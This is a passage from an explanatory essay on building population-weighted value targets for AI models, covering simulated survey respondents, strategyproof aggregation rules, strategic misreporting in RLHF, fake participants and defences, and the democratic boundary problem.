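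Across 131 countries and four small models, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was between 0.27 and 0.29. Asking the models about each country directly gave 0.32 to 0.42. Using equal group weights instead of population shares reduced the distance by less than 0.01, so on these questions the group weights mattered far less than the quality of the predictions.

An error of 0.27 is large compared with the effects of weighting countries differently. On the same measure, the headcount and equal-country targets for drinking differ by 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the base of the logarithm. A poor estimate of opinion in an unsurveyed country could therefore cause a larger error than the wrong exponent. The comparison is rough because errors for different countries would partly cancel in a worldwide target, but it suggests that a developer with a limited budget should pay for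 interviews in unsurveyed countries before refining the weights.

Real survey answers from other countries or on other questions do not always help. Wu and colleagues also tested a method that trains models on real distributions and then predicts answers to new questions. It had a lower error than the demographic method with one of the four models (0.22 compared with 0.29) and a higher error with the other three.

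Simulated citizens also have a mixed record. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), early work by Argyle and coauthors reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys, but Bisbee and coauthors later found that simulated answers misrepresented the variation among real people. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that simulations of a Chilean survey were much more accurate on some questions than on others, and that simulations of Lithuanian employees had plausible averages but distorted relationships between answers.

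The most detailed recent test, Kumagae and Kaneko's *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), compares people's full sets of answers instead of single answers. The researchers had six models answer 100 survey questions as Americans with given characteristics, then matched each real respondent to the simulated person with the most similar answers. They took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a match and divided it by the same measure calculated between real respondents. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated people match real respondents as closely as another human sample does.

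On the American part of the World Values Survey, the models' ratios were between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real shares, which creates people with no consistent outlook, gave 1.16. The models also did worse than independent draws on an American election survey. Correcting the models' shares on every question lowered their ratios on the first survey to between 1.13 and 1.15, still worse than a real sample. Stronger models usually did better, but none beat a simple statistical model, which had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers. Newer language models may narrow the gap.

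This failure is harmless if a model samples each answer separately, because the target then contains only the shares for each question. It matters if the model keeps one outlook throughout a conversation, or if the developer wants to reweight people by their beliefs. For example, a simulated population might contain the right numbers of religious people and opponents of abortion, but the wrong number of people who are both. Giving religious people more weight would then have the wrong effect on the answers about abortion.

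Simulations can also mislead a developer about how much weights matter. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* cites a benchmark in which language models treated demographic identity as more predictive of attitudes than it really is. Suppose two groups differ by 20 points in reality but by 40 points in a simulation. Moving a tenth of the total weight from one group to the other changes the real target by 2 points, but the simulated target by 4. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that researchers must test each simulation method for each use, and cannot infer its accuracy from a model's general ability. An analysis of weights is one such use, so it needs real answers from the groups whose weights change.

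### Testing the effect on a trained model

All the distances so far are between targets, and a trained model may not follow its target closely. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) provides some evidence that weights affect a trained model's behaviour. It compared copies of a model trained on the same human-written responses, with either equal weights or weights based on human preferences. Weighting the responses either toward or away from what people preferred made the model fit the full range of human responses less well than equal weighting did.

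In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) come closer to testing a choice of population. They trained one model on the preferences of all 1,394 people in a data set. For a second model, they weighted each person by their chance of selection in a lottery for panels that match the demographics of American adults. For a third, they used only the preferences of one such panel of 145 people. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

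The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, and the panel model did so in 61.8%. Sana and colleagues prove that training on a panel has, averaged over all possible panels, the same objective as training with the weights, so the weights alone cannot explain the panel's larger advantage. The particular 145 people on the panel may explain it. Another possible explanation is that the panel model saw each of its examples about ten times as often, although the ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened its training. The panel matched American demographics but was not a sample of Americans, since only 56 of its members were based in the United States.

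Even the 52.0% result reflects two changes, because the second model's training added demographic weights and also stopped giving more influence to people who had made more comparisons. The experiment measures which model follows the principles better, not how often each model gives a particular answer.

A published sensitivity analysis of a real training target would show much more about the effect of these choices. The developer would release each group's answers and sample sizes, recompute the target for several populations and weighting rules, and list the questions whose target answers change most. It would then train copies of the same model on at least two of these targets and compare how often each copy gives each answer, including in response to open-ended requests and when acting for a user.

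The developer would also need to train several copies on each target to tell whether a small difference comes from the weights, because even copies trained on the same target can differ by chance. The confidence interval around Sana and colleagues' 52.0%, from 50.6% to 53.4%, reflects variation between test questions, not between training runs.

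## Strategic misreporting by individuals and organized groups

The calculations so far assume that people answer honestly. But some people who know that a developer will train a model on their answers may benefit from misreporting their views. How much they can gain depends on how the developer combines the answers, and they can gain less under sampling than under almost any other rule.

### Why honesty pays under a random ballot

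In a random ballot, each person names one answer, and the model draws a person with probability proportional to their weight and gives the answer that person named. For example, someone with weight *w* might value "a universal basic income" at 1, "wider access to education" at 0.6 and every other answer at 0. Their report matters only if they are drawn, so naming the basic income adds *w* to their expected satisfaction, while naming education adds 0.6*w*. Misreporting education as their favorite would therefore lower their expected satisfaction by 0.4*w* whatever anyone else reports, so they have no reason to predict other people's answers before giving their own.

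The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that hardly any other rule has this property. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) states the theorem as saying that the only rules that are both strategyproof and *ex post* efficient give each voter a fixed chance of selection and follow the selected voter's first choice. An *ex post* efficient rule never picks an answer if there is another that everyone prefers. The theorem applies to questions with at least three possible answers. With only two, a majority vote is also strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less can only help it win.

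The theorem allows any fixed weights, so it does not determine whether to weight by person, country or expertise. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody's weight may depend on their own report. Survey weights break this condition when they rely on what respondents say about themselves. In the earlier example of a sample with too many graduates, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would count three times as much.

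If the selected person likes two answers equally, the developer can draw a second person to choose between them. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), this procedure is still strategyproof and *ex post* efficient, but no way of handling ties, including this one, keeps the random ballot strategyproof and also passes a stricter efficiency test that compares whole lotteries.

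Gibbard's theorem also assumes that people want the model to give their favourite answer as often as possible, but some may want a balanced mix. Suppose 80% of a population names one answer, and someone who agrees with it would still like the model to give the opposing view 40% of the time. That person does better by naming the opposing view. Others may lie on one question to influence the model's answers to another, since the developer has to extrapolate from survey questions to the ones users ask. Someone who doesn't mind a sugar tax might claim to oppose it, hoping to make the model's answers less favourable to regulation in general.

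### Compromises and coalitions

A random ballot protects against individuals, but a group can gain by lying together. Suppose two people with equal weight have opposite first choices, each worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Both value a compromise at 0.9. If both are honest, each gets their favourite half the time, for an expected satisfaction of 0.5. If both name the compromise, each gets 0.9. The table lists the first person's satisfaction and then the second's:

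| | Second names favourite | Second names compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **First names favourite** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.45 |
| **First names compromise** | 0.45, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Each person still does better by naming their favourite, whatever the other does, so the agreement holds only if they trust each other or can check each other's answers. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that no *ex post* efficient rule can prevent groups from gaining by coordinating their misreports.

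This lie does no harm, because both people end up better off. More generally, a coalition under a random ballot can redirect only its own weight, so members who hold 10% of the weight determine 10% of the answers, however they coordinate. Honest reporting causes the bigger problem in this example, because the model then never gives the answer that almost satisfies everyone.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, propose two voting methods that find such compromises while still giving minorities a proportional share of power. In the first, the Nash Lottery, people rate every answer, and the rule chooses the probabilities *q<sub>y</sub>* that maximize

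$$\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_y r_{iy}\, q_y\Big)$$

where *r<sub>iy</sub>* is person *i*'s rating of answer *y*. If everyone rates one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, the result is the population's shares, by the same mathematics that made logarithmic satisfaction favour weighting by person. In the two-person example, the rule always picks the compromise.

The Nash Lottery is not strategyproof. If the first person falsely rates the compromise at 0.4 instead of 0.9, the rule selects the compromise with probability 5/6 and that person's favourite with probability 1/6. The first person's expected satisfaction rises from 0.9 to about 0.92, and the other person's falls to 0.75.

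In the second method, MaxParC, each person's rating is a conditional promise. A rating of 13 for an answer means "I will approve of this if fewer than 13% of voters don't". After determining who approves of which answers, the method draws one person at random and picks the most widely approved answer among those that person approves. A voter can therefore support a compromise without risking being the only one to do so.

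Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, with some voters acting strategically. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was 57% under a random ballot, 61% under both new methods, and about 67% under most of the majority methods. Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over "lazy" ones. The voters were artificial, so this result is only suggestive of how real people would behave.

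With either method, the model would no longer match the distribution of first choices. If everyone accepted some compromise, the model would give that compromise every time. This may be an improvement when people want a workable answer, but it fails when the developer wants the model's answers to reflect a real disagreement.

### When the model gives the most common answer

Tactical voting becomes a problem again if the model always gives the most common answer instead of sampling. In the city example with equal weights for each district, 40% of the weight supported keeping current access for cars, 37% supported expanding the car-free streets broadly and 23% supported expanding them with exemptions. Suppose people in the last group would rather have a broad expansion than none. If some of them, with 4% of the total weight, switch their answer to "expand broadly", it leads by 41% to 40%, and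 the model changes what it tells every user. With sampling, the same switch changes only 4 answers in 100, and it makes the people who switched less likely to hear the answer they prefer most.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can create a similar incentive. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, the method picks the response with the highest *Borda score*. With three possible responses, a response gets two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it third.

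Suppose raters' first choices get two points and their second choices get one. If 51 raters prefer A to B to C, and 49 prefer B to A to C, A wins by 151 points to 149. But if three of the 49 falsely rank C second and A last, A falls to 148 points and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, so a developer collecting feedback has to consider incentives as well as data quality.

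### Averages and medians

When a developer averages people's ratings, a person can pull the result toward their own ideal by exaggerating. Suppose three people rate from 0 to 10 how cautious a model should be, and their ideals are 4, 6 and 8. If they all report their ideals, the mean and the median are both 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4.67, much closer to that person's ideal, but the median stays at 6. The first person could change the median only by reporting a number above 6, which would move it further from 4.

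People can also gain by misreporting when they say how often the model should give each answer instead of naming one answer. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) studies voters who divide a budget among projects, which is mathematically the same task. If the first project has little support, a voter who wants a 60/40 split can report 100/0 to pull the average closer to 60/40.

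Medians can also produce an unrepresentative or invalid distribution. If 100 people want the model to give only the first of two answers and 99 want it to give only the second, the median is 100% for the first and 0% for the second, which ignores the preferences of nearly half the population. If three people each want a different one of three answers, the median for every answer is zero, so the medians do not add up to 100%.

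Freeman and colleagues solve both problems by adding fixed, invented reports, which they call *phantoms*. For two answers and *n* people, the rule places *n* + 1 phantoms at equal intervals from 0 to 1 and takes the median of all the reports. With three people, the phantoms are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If one person wants the first answer all the time and the other two never want it, the seven reports in order are 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The median is 1/3, which is the share of people who want the first answer.

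If three people's ideals are 40%, 60% and 80%, the rule gives 60%, and the person who wants 40% cannot lower this by reporting zero. Freeman and colleagues show that when there are two answers, this is the only strategyproof rule that treats people alike, responds smoothly to their reports and gives proportional shares when each person wants only one answer.

For more answers, the rule spaces the phantoms evenly between 0 and an upper limit, then raises that limit until the medians for all the answers add up to 100%. It remains strategyproof if people judge a distribution by the sum of its absolute differences from their ideal, which is twice the total variation distance. However, the result is sometimes inefficient, meaning another distribution would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. Freeman and colleagues prove that every proportional rule in this family can produce inefficient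 results.

### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage lying can do when a developer trains a model to maximize raters' average satisfaction. They model each rater's satisfaction with a response as a weighted sum of the features that rater cares about.

One of their proofs uses an example with two raters and two responses, illustrated here with made-up features. The first rater cares only about humour and the second only about detail. The first response has half a unit of each, and the second has three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail. If both raters report honestly, the model chooses the first response because it gives them a total satisfaction of 1, compared with 0.75 for the second. If the first rater claims to dislike detail as much as they like humour, the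 first response's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the model chooses the second. The first rater's actual satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

With more raters, the damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In the worst case, one rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else gains great influence by pretending to care about a feature that nobody cares about. The proof shows that such a case exists, but it provides little evidence about how often one would occur in practice.

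Preventing misreporting can also make the outcome worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best model. The compromise example helps explain why. Suppose 100 people have different first choices, each worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other 99, and all of them value a compromise at 0.9. A random ballot, which is strategyproof, gives each person an expected satisfaction of 0.01, while the compromise would give everyone 0.9.

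They also propose a method that estimates how much each rater values every feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in those estimates. The guarantee requires that the model be able to raise or lower each feature independently. This might hold for humour and detail, but it fails for brevity and detail, because adding detail makes a response longer.

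If the assumptions hold, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons per rater grows. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible responses, the loss in average satisfaction is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons each rater makes. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 raters to 100 requires 100 times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same. The guarantee therefore suits a small panel that works for a long time better than a survey in which thousands of people each answer a few questions.

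### Capping a group's influence by its size

Kim and colleagues set a different goal, which they call *population-bounded manipulability*. Suppose a share *w* of the raters have the same first choice, and they may misreport the rest of their preferences however they like. A rule meets the standard if the probability of the group's favourite can never exceed

$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

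Only a group that includes everybody can then make the model always give its favourite answer. A random ballot meets the strictest version of the condition, with *γ*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *γ*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so a group with 10% of the population gets at most 10% of the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback fails every version of the condition.

A developer who has only comparisons between pairs of responses cannot run a random ballot, because these comparisons don't reveal first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50. Every pair also splits 50/50 if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C.

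Kim and colleagues work around this by estimating the largest share of people who could have each response as their favourite. If a response gets 30%, 45% and 60% support against its three rivals, at most 30% of people can rank it first. Their method sets each response's probability in proportion to this upper limit, *u*. It guarantees that a manipulating group gets at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \le \frac{w + 1}{2}$$

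of the answers. For a group with 10% of the population, the general guarantee is only 55%, which is a weak cap. If *u* is 30%, the more exact limit is 25%, still two and a half times the group's share.

The method did much better in a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A manipulating group raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary preference training, but by less than 0.1 points under one version of the new method. A developer who plans to sample can avoid most of this problem by asking people for their first choice.

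The cap limits groups relative to their share of the data, but individuals may still gain by lying within that limit. The cap also doesn't stop a group from inflating its share by adding members to the panel.

### Building a random ballot into one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could implement a random ballot. The developer could train a separate model for each person and choose one at random for every question. In their theory, a single model can give each person the same average satisfaction as this random choice, because its probabilities can match the mix of answers that the separate models would give. In some cases the match is only approximate, but the developer can make it as close as they like.

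They also find that ordinary training on pooled ratings can amount to a random ballot if the training questions resemble users' questions, each rater always picks the response they prefer, each supplies the same share of the ratings on every question, and the model gives answers with the probabilities it learned. The last condition reconciles their result with the Borda example and with Slocum and colleagues' finding that training can turn an 80/20 split into near certainty. If two developers collected identical ratings, but one kept the learned probabilities and the other trained the model to maximize its score, raters would have a reason to lie only to the second.

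The theory assumes that the developer knows what users will ask and that people's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, an assumption Kleine Buening and colleagues also make. Each question is a choice between two responses, so other rules, including a majority vote on each question, are also strategyproof.

Honest reports can still produce a bad result when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. Suppose 99 people each get a benefit of 1 from the first answer, while one person gets a benefit of 1,000 from the second, perhaps because the first would reveal that person's home address. A random ballot selects the first answer 99% of the time, for an expected total benefit of about 108. Choosing between the answers by coin toss would give about 550. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses have no upper limit.

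Losses were limited in data on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, the random ballot and the rule that maximized total satisfaction both left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. This supports keeping separate limits on serious harm, whatever rule the developer uses for ordinary disagreements.

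### Organized groups and false members

Misreporting preferences is only one way to manipulate a value target. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies manipulations by what they change and by whether they work through the system's design or its operation:

| | Through design | Through operation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (who counts) | Counting only allies | Killing rivals |
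| Measurement (how to find out their values) | Asking loaded questions | Forcing rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation (how to combine those values) | Gerrymandering | None |

Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics and persuading people with good arguments. If a campaign changes the minds of 5% of the public, a faithful target should move by 5 points. The developer's data would look the same if the campaign had instead persuaded those people to lie about their views. As Baum argues, any standard for telling good influence from bad must therefore come from outside the survey results.

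Groups can also recruit selectively. If a group is a share *s* of the population and its members are *r* times as likely as other people to take part, its share of the respondents is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-s)}$$

A group with 10% of the population whose members are five times as likely to answer as everyone else makes up 36% of the respondents. Survey weights can correct this if the group corresponds to a region or an age bracket, but not if its members share only an opinion, such as opposition to car-free streets, because no census records how many people hold it.

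Survey weights can even increase the influence of people who falsely claim to belong to a group. Suppose a group is 10% of the population, but only 20 of its members answer a survey. Ten impostors then join them. The developer gives the group its full 10% of the weight, and the impostors are a third of its respondents, so they control 3.3% of the target. In a survey of 1,000 people, ten ordinary respondents would control about 1%. In general, *m* impostors among *g* genuine members of a group with weight *W* control

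$$W \, \frac{m}{m+g}$$

of the target. The most attractive groups to infiltrate are those with a lot of weight and few respondents, which are often the groups that survey weights are meant to help.

Weighting by country makes small countries' samples much more valuable to an attacker. Suppose every UN member supplies 1,000 genuine respondents and an organized group adds 1,000 impostors to one country's sample. The impostors would control this much of a worldwide target:

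| | Weighting by person | Weighting by country |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors in Iceland's sample | 0.0025% | 0.26% |
| Impostors in India's sample | 9% | 0.26% |

Under equal country weights, the impostors in Iceland have as much influence as about 21 million people would have if everyone in the world were weighted equally. But under weighting by person, the same number of impostors would have much more influence in India if its sample is no larger than Iceland's. A developer who weights by person can reduce this risk by making each country's sample proportional to its population, so that every respondent has the same weight. The budget would then pay for very few interviews in Iceland, and the developer would learn little about Icelanders' opinions.

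### Fake participation in practice

Large-scale impersonation has already happened in US rulemaking, where federal agencies invite the public to comment on proposed regulations. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

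The Republic's *NY AG* reports that a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents each. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. If the comments had been survey responses used to set a value target, genuine participants would have held less than a fifth of the weight.

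Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on retirement accounts, some of them in the names of dead people.

Even the reported number of comments can be wrong. Journalists reported that a proposal on federal grants had received 500,000 comments, but the true figure was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, had found that anyone could inflate the total displayed on the government's website. The agency that runs the site fixed the flaw that September.

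US agencies have some protection against inflated comment counts. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the substance of distinct arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A million copies of one argument therefore need not count for more than a single copy. A distributional target lacks this protection because it consists entirely of how many people hold each view.

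Online surveys and public rankings of AI models based on user votes are open to the same abuse when one person can pose as many people. Language models make this abuse harder to detect because they can write thousands of differently worded answers that seem to come from different people. Paying people to answer adds a financial motive, so some false answers may come from people who have no interest in the model's values.

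### Defences and what they cost

Random selection is the best defence against volunteers who organize. Suppose 10,000 people coordinate to influence a panel of 1,000 American adults. If anyone may join, they could outnumber everyone else ten to one. If the developer invites people at random and everyone accepts, there is about a 4% chance that any of the 10,000 are on the panel.

Low response rates weaken this protection. If 3% of other people accept their invitations, a rate like that of Pew's 2024 study, members of a movement who all accept are about 33 times as likely to join the panel. A movement of 1% of adults would then make up a quarter of the panel, compared with 2% if half of all other people accepted. Paying respondents well and contacting them repeatedly therefore helps protect the panel from organized groups as well as include more people.

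Random selection also requires a list of people to select from. Homeless people and recent migrants are often missing from such lists, and some countries have no reliable list. An open call reaches some of these people, so a developer could use one to collect arguments and possible answers, then use a random sample to determine the shares.

Identity checks stop one person from answering many times and make it harder to use the names of the dead. But they exclude people without documents, and may scare off noncitizens or dissidents who don't want a record of their participation. If half of a group lacks documents and the developer still gives the group its full weight, the answers of the documented half are used to represent the whole group. Checks may also cause misreporting, because people who fear that the government can see their answers have a reason to give safe ones. An independent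 organization could confirm identities and pass on the answers without names.

An identity document proves a person's age but usually not their religion, their politics or their experience of poverty. To prevent all false claims of group membership, a developer would have to weight only groups that official records can confirm. This would exclude many of the groups that a census overlooks, including some with good reason to want representation.

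Medians are useful for ratings on a scale, such as how cautious a model should be. A few extreme reports move a median very little, so a handful of impostors have limited influence. When people instead report what share each answer should get, a plain median can give no share to an answer favored by a large minority, so a developer should use Freeman and colleagues' rule or have each person name one answer.

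Capping individual weights reduces the influence of genuine group members as well as impostors. In the survey of 1,000 people with ten impostors, each respondent in the infiltrated group has a survey weight of 3.3. A cap of 2 reduces the impostors' share of the target from 3.3% to about 2.1%, but it also reduces the genuine members' share from 6.7% to about 4.2%, although they were already underrepresented. Recruiting more genuine members works better. With 100 of them instead of 20, the same ten impostors would control only 0.9% of the target, and the cap would not reduce anyone's weight.

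These measures do not restrain the developer, who can manipulate the target even if every respondent answers truthfully. Baum warns that designers can compare several ethically defensible rules and pick the one that produces the result they want. In the 25-country data, the choice between weighting by person and by country determines whether a majority calls homosexuality morally unacceptable. A developer who knew this could choose the weighting for its result and then defend it on principle.

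A developer can reduce this suspicion by publishing the population, the weights and the way the model will use the answers before collecting any data. Respondents could also check that honesty is in their interest. But the developer would then have to follow the published rule even after discovering a mistake in it, or publicly explain why it needs to change. Advance publication is also less convincing for questions that pollsters have already asked, since the developer may know the results before choosing the weights.

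## Whether a distribution avoids the legitimacy problem of a single target

Suppose a developer announces its population and weights before collecting data, invites people at random and gets honest answers from all of them. People whose views carry little weight can still ask what gave the developer the right to choose that population. They are questioning the choice's *legitimacy*, meaning whether the people subject to it have reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently.

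The usual complaint about a single target is that it lets a few people impose their values on everyone else. Gabriel warns that with a powerful technology, this could become a form of domination even if the values were correct. With a distributional target, the developer's moral opinions need not appear in the model's answers. But someone still has to impose a population and weights, and reasonable people disagree about those too.

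### Baum's three decisions

Seth Baum raised this objection in 2020 against all proposals to make an AI system follow the aggregate views of society. He argued that society has no single aggregate view, and that designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Some people favour such proposals because everyone should have a say in decisions that affect them. Others hope that designers can avoid making moral choices by leaving the ethics to society.

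The choice of how to measure people's values and the choice of how to combine them can each change the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and a designer could claim that either car follows her real values. Combining values went wrong in Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from every exchange with users. The people who wrote to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities.

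Baum argues that even if society makes these three decisions as well, how it discusses them depends on how someone set up the process. For example, women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that following society's views can at most reduce how much designers impose their own, which leaves open how large the reduction is.

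A distribution avoids one of the difficulties Baum describes. Suppose three people rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one while meeting a few mild conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A distributional target doesn't need a collective ranking. If the three people have equal weight, it gives each answer a third of the time, and the only aggregation decision left is how to set the weights.

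*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that combining people's judgments naively can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. For example, one person might believe that fish feel pain, that eating animals that feel pain is wrong, and therefore that eating fish is wrong. A second person might accept only the first claim, and a third only the second. Majorities would then accept each premise but reject the conclusion. A model that samples each answer separately can contradict itself in the same way. Sampling one person and following that person's views for the whole conversation avoids this.

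*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* is optimistic that voting theory provides tools for preventing such problems. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that combining people's opinions cannot replace moral reasoning and "merely relocates it", often to where it is harder to see. Both positions can be right, because a good voting rule can prevent contradictions without justifying the choice of voters.

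### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who may take part in a democratic decision the *boundary problem*. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, points out that a democratic method makes a decision democratic only if the right group uses it. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot settle who belongs to the group. In a passage that Tännsjö quotes, Whelan calls this a "logically prior matter", because a vote requires a set of voters.

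A vote doesn't help decide whose values a model's target should include, because the result can depend on who is allowed to vote. Suppose a town of 70 adult citizens and 30 adult noncitizens wants to decide whether noncitizens should count. All the noncitizens and 28 of the citizens say yes. The proposal fails with 60% against if only citizens vote, but passes with 58% in favor if all the adults do.

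The all-affected principle, cited earlier as a reason to count future people, is the best-known attempt to settle who belongs in the group without a vote. It would give people downwind of a polluting country a say in that country's pollution policy. But who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group.

Robert Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which is almost everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this view, even buying a candy bar affects poor people in South Asia, because the buyer could have sent them the money. Some theorists take the principle as an argument for world government.

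Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower rule, under which a state should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions it has the legal authority and capacity to take. Adapted to AI, this would cover everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of behaviour that the developer can control. That would mainly be claimants, their families and taxpayers for a model that decides benefit claims, and probably most of humanity for a general-purpose assistant with a billion users.

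Even this version leaves open how much each person should count. A claimant who could lose her home has more at stake than a taxpayer who could save a few cents. Equal weights would ignore that difference, but weighting people by their stakes would require someone to measure those stakes.

People can also have a say without having a vote. When pollution from the United States causes acid rain in Canada, the Canadian government can negotiate for less pollution or for compensation without Canadians voting in American elections. A developer could likewise give an affected group the right to object to a model's behaviour, or make a binding agreement with them about it, without adding them to the reference population.

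The other main answers are the all-subjected principle, which includes people whom a decision coerces or places under a duty, and the affinity principle, which includes people with shared national, social or cultural ties. Valentini reports in *Who Should Decide?* that the affinity principle has the least support of the three. If Steingrüber and Baum are right that users who can easily switch assistants are not coerced, the all-subjected principle applies much more clearly to a benefit claimant than to someone chatting with one of several assistants.

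In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle satisfactory. He would settle together where and to whom decisions apply, who takes part in them, and which issues they cover. This suits AI models fairly well, because different populations could set the target for different questions. A city's residents could set it for the city's traffic planning, and humanity could set it for advice on carbon emissions. Someone would still have to decide which population each question belongs to, and many questions would be hard to assign.

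Gabriel discusses a proposal by Mahendra Prasad to match the kind of approval to the importance of the decision. Designers could delegate an AI system's low-level rules, while its "constitution", which sets its basic goals and how it is governed, would need stronger endorsement, such as a vote. A vote can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, and Gabriel thinks this makes the principle binding in a way that a good argument alone does not. But the vote itself needs rules, and Gabriel sees a risk of regress if those rules must be endorsed too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* includes among its unsolved problems how societies that disagree can choose a constitution.

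### What free weights allow

The regress matters more because a designer who can set any weights has a great deal of power over the target. If each person gives one answer, the designer can reach any distribution over the answers that at least one person gives. For example, the designer can make a model recommend broad expansion of the car-free streets 90% of the time by giving 90% of the weight to people who recommend it. Giving all the weight to one person produces a point target, so without some limit on the weights, a designer can use a distributional target to impose any single view that somebody already holds.

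Weighting whole groups leaves the designer less room to choose the target. In the city example, support for "keep current access" ranges from 10% to 80% across the three districts, so any set of district weights gives a target within that range. Using the same weights for every question restricts the designer further. If everyone who wants lower taxes also wants less regulation, no single set of weights can give lower taxes a larger share of the target than less regulation.

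A designer who is unsure which weights are right might try averaging several weighting schemes. Suppose scheme *k* gives person or group *i* the weight *w<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>*, and the designer gives that scheme a share *c<sub>k</sub>* of the average. Then

$$\sum_k c_k \Big(\sum_i w_i^{(k)} p_i\Big) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_k c_k\, w_i^{(k)}\Big)\, p_i$$

The bracket on the right is another weight. In the survey of 25 countries, the share of people who call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable is 52% when weighted by person and 30% when weighted by country. An even average of the two rules gives 41%, and India's weight becomes about 22%, halfway between its weights under the two rules. Putting 80% on weighting by person gives 48%. Averaging the even and 80/20 proposals would produce another weighting scheme, and someone would still have to choose the shares.

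Averaging may still be a sensible compromise, since the result always lies between the schemes being averaged, but it doesn't remove the need to choose.

### Equal weights in a fixed population

A designer has much less freedom to shape the target if everyone in a fixed population counts equally. The target is then the share of people who give each answer. The designer can still influence the result by how they word the questions and handle people who don't respond, but can no longer pick a result and then find weights that produce it.

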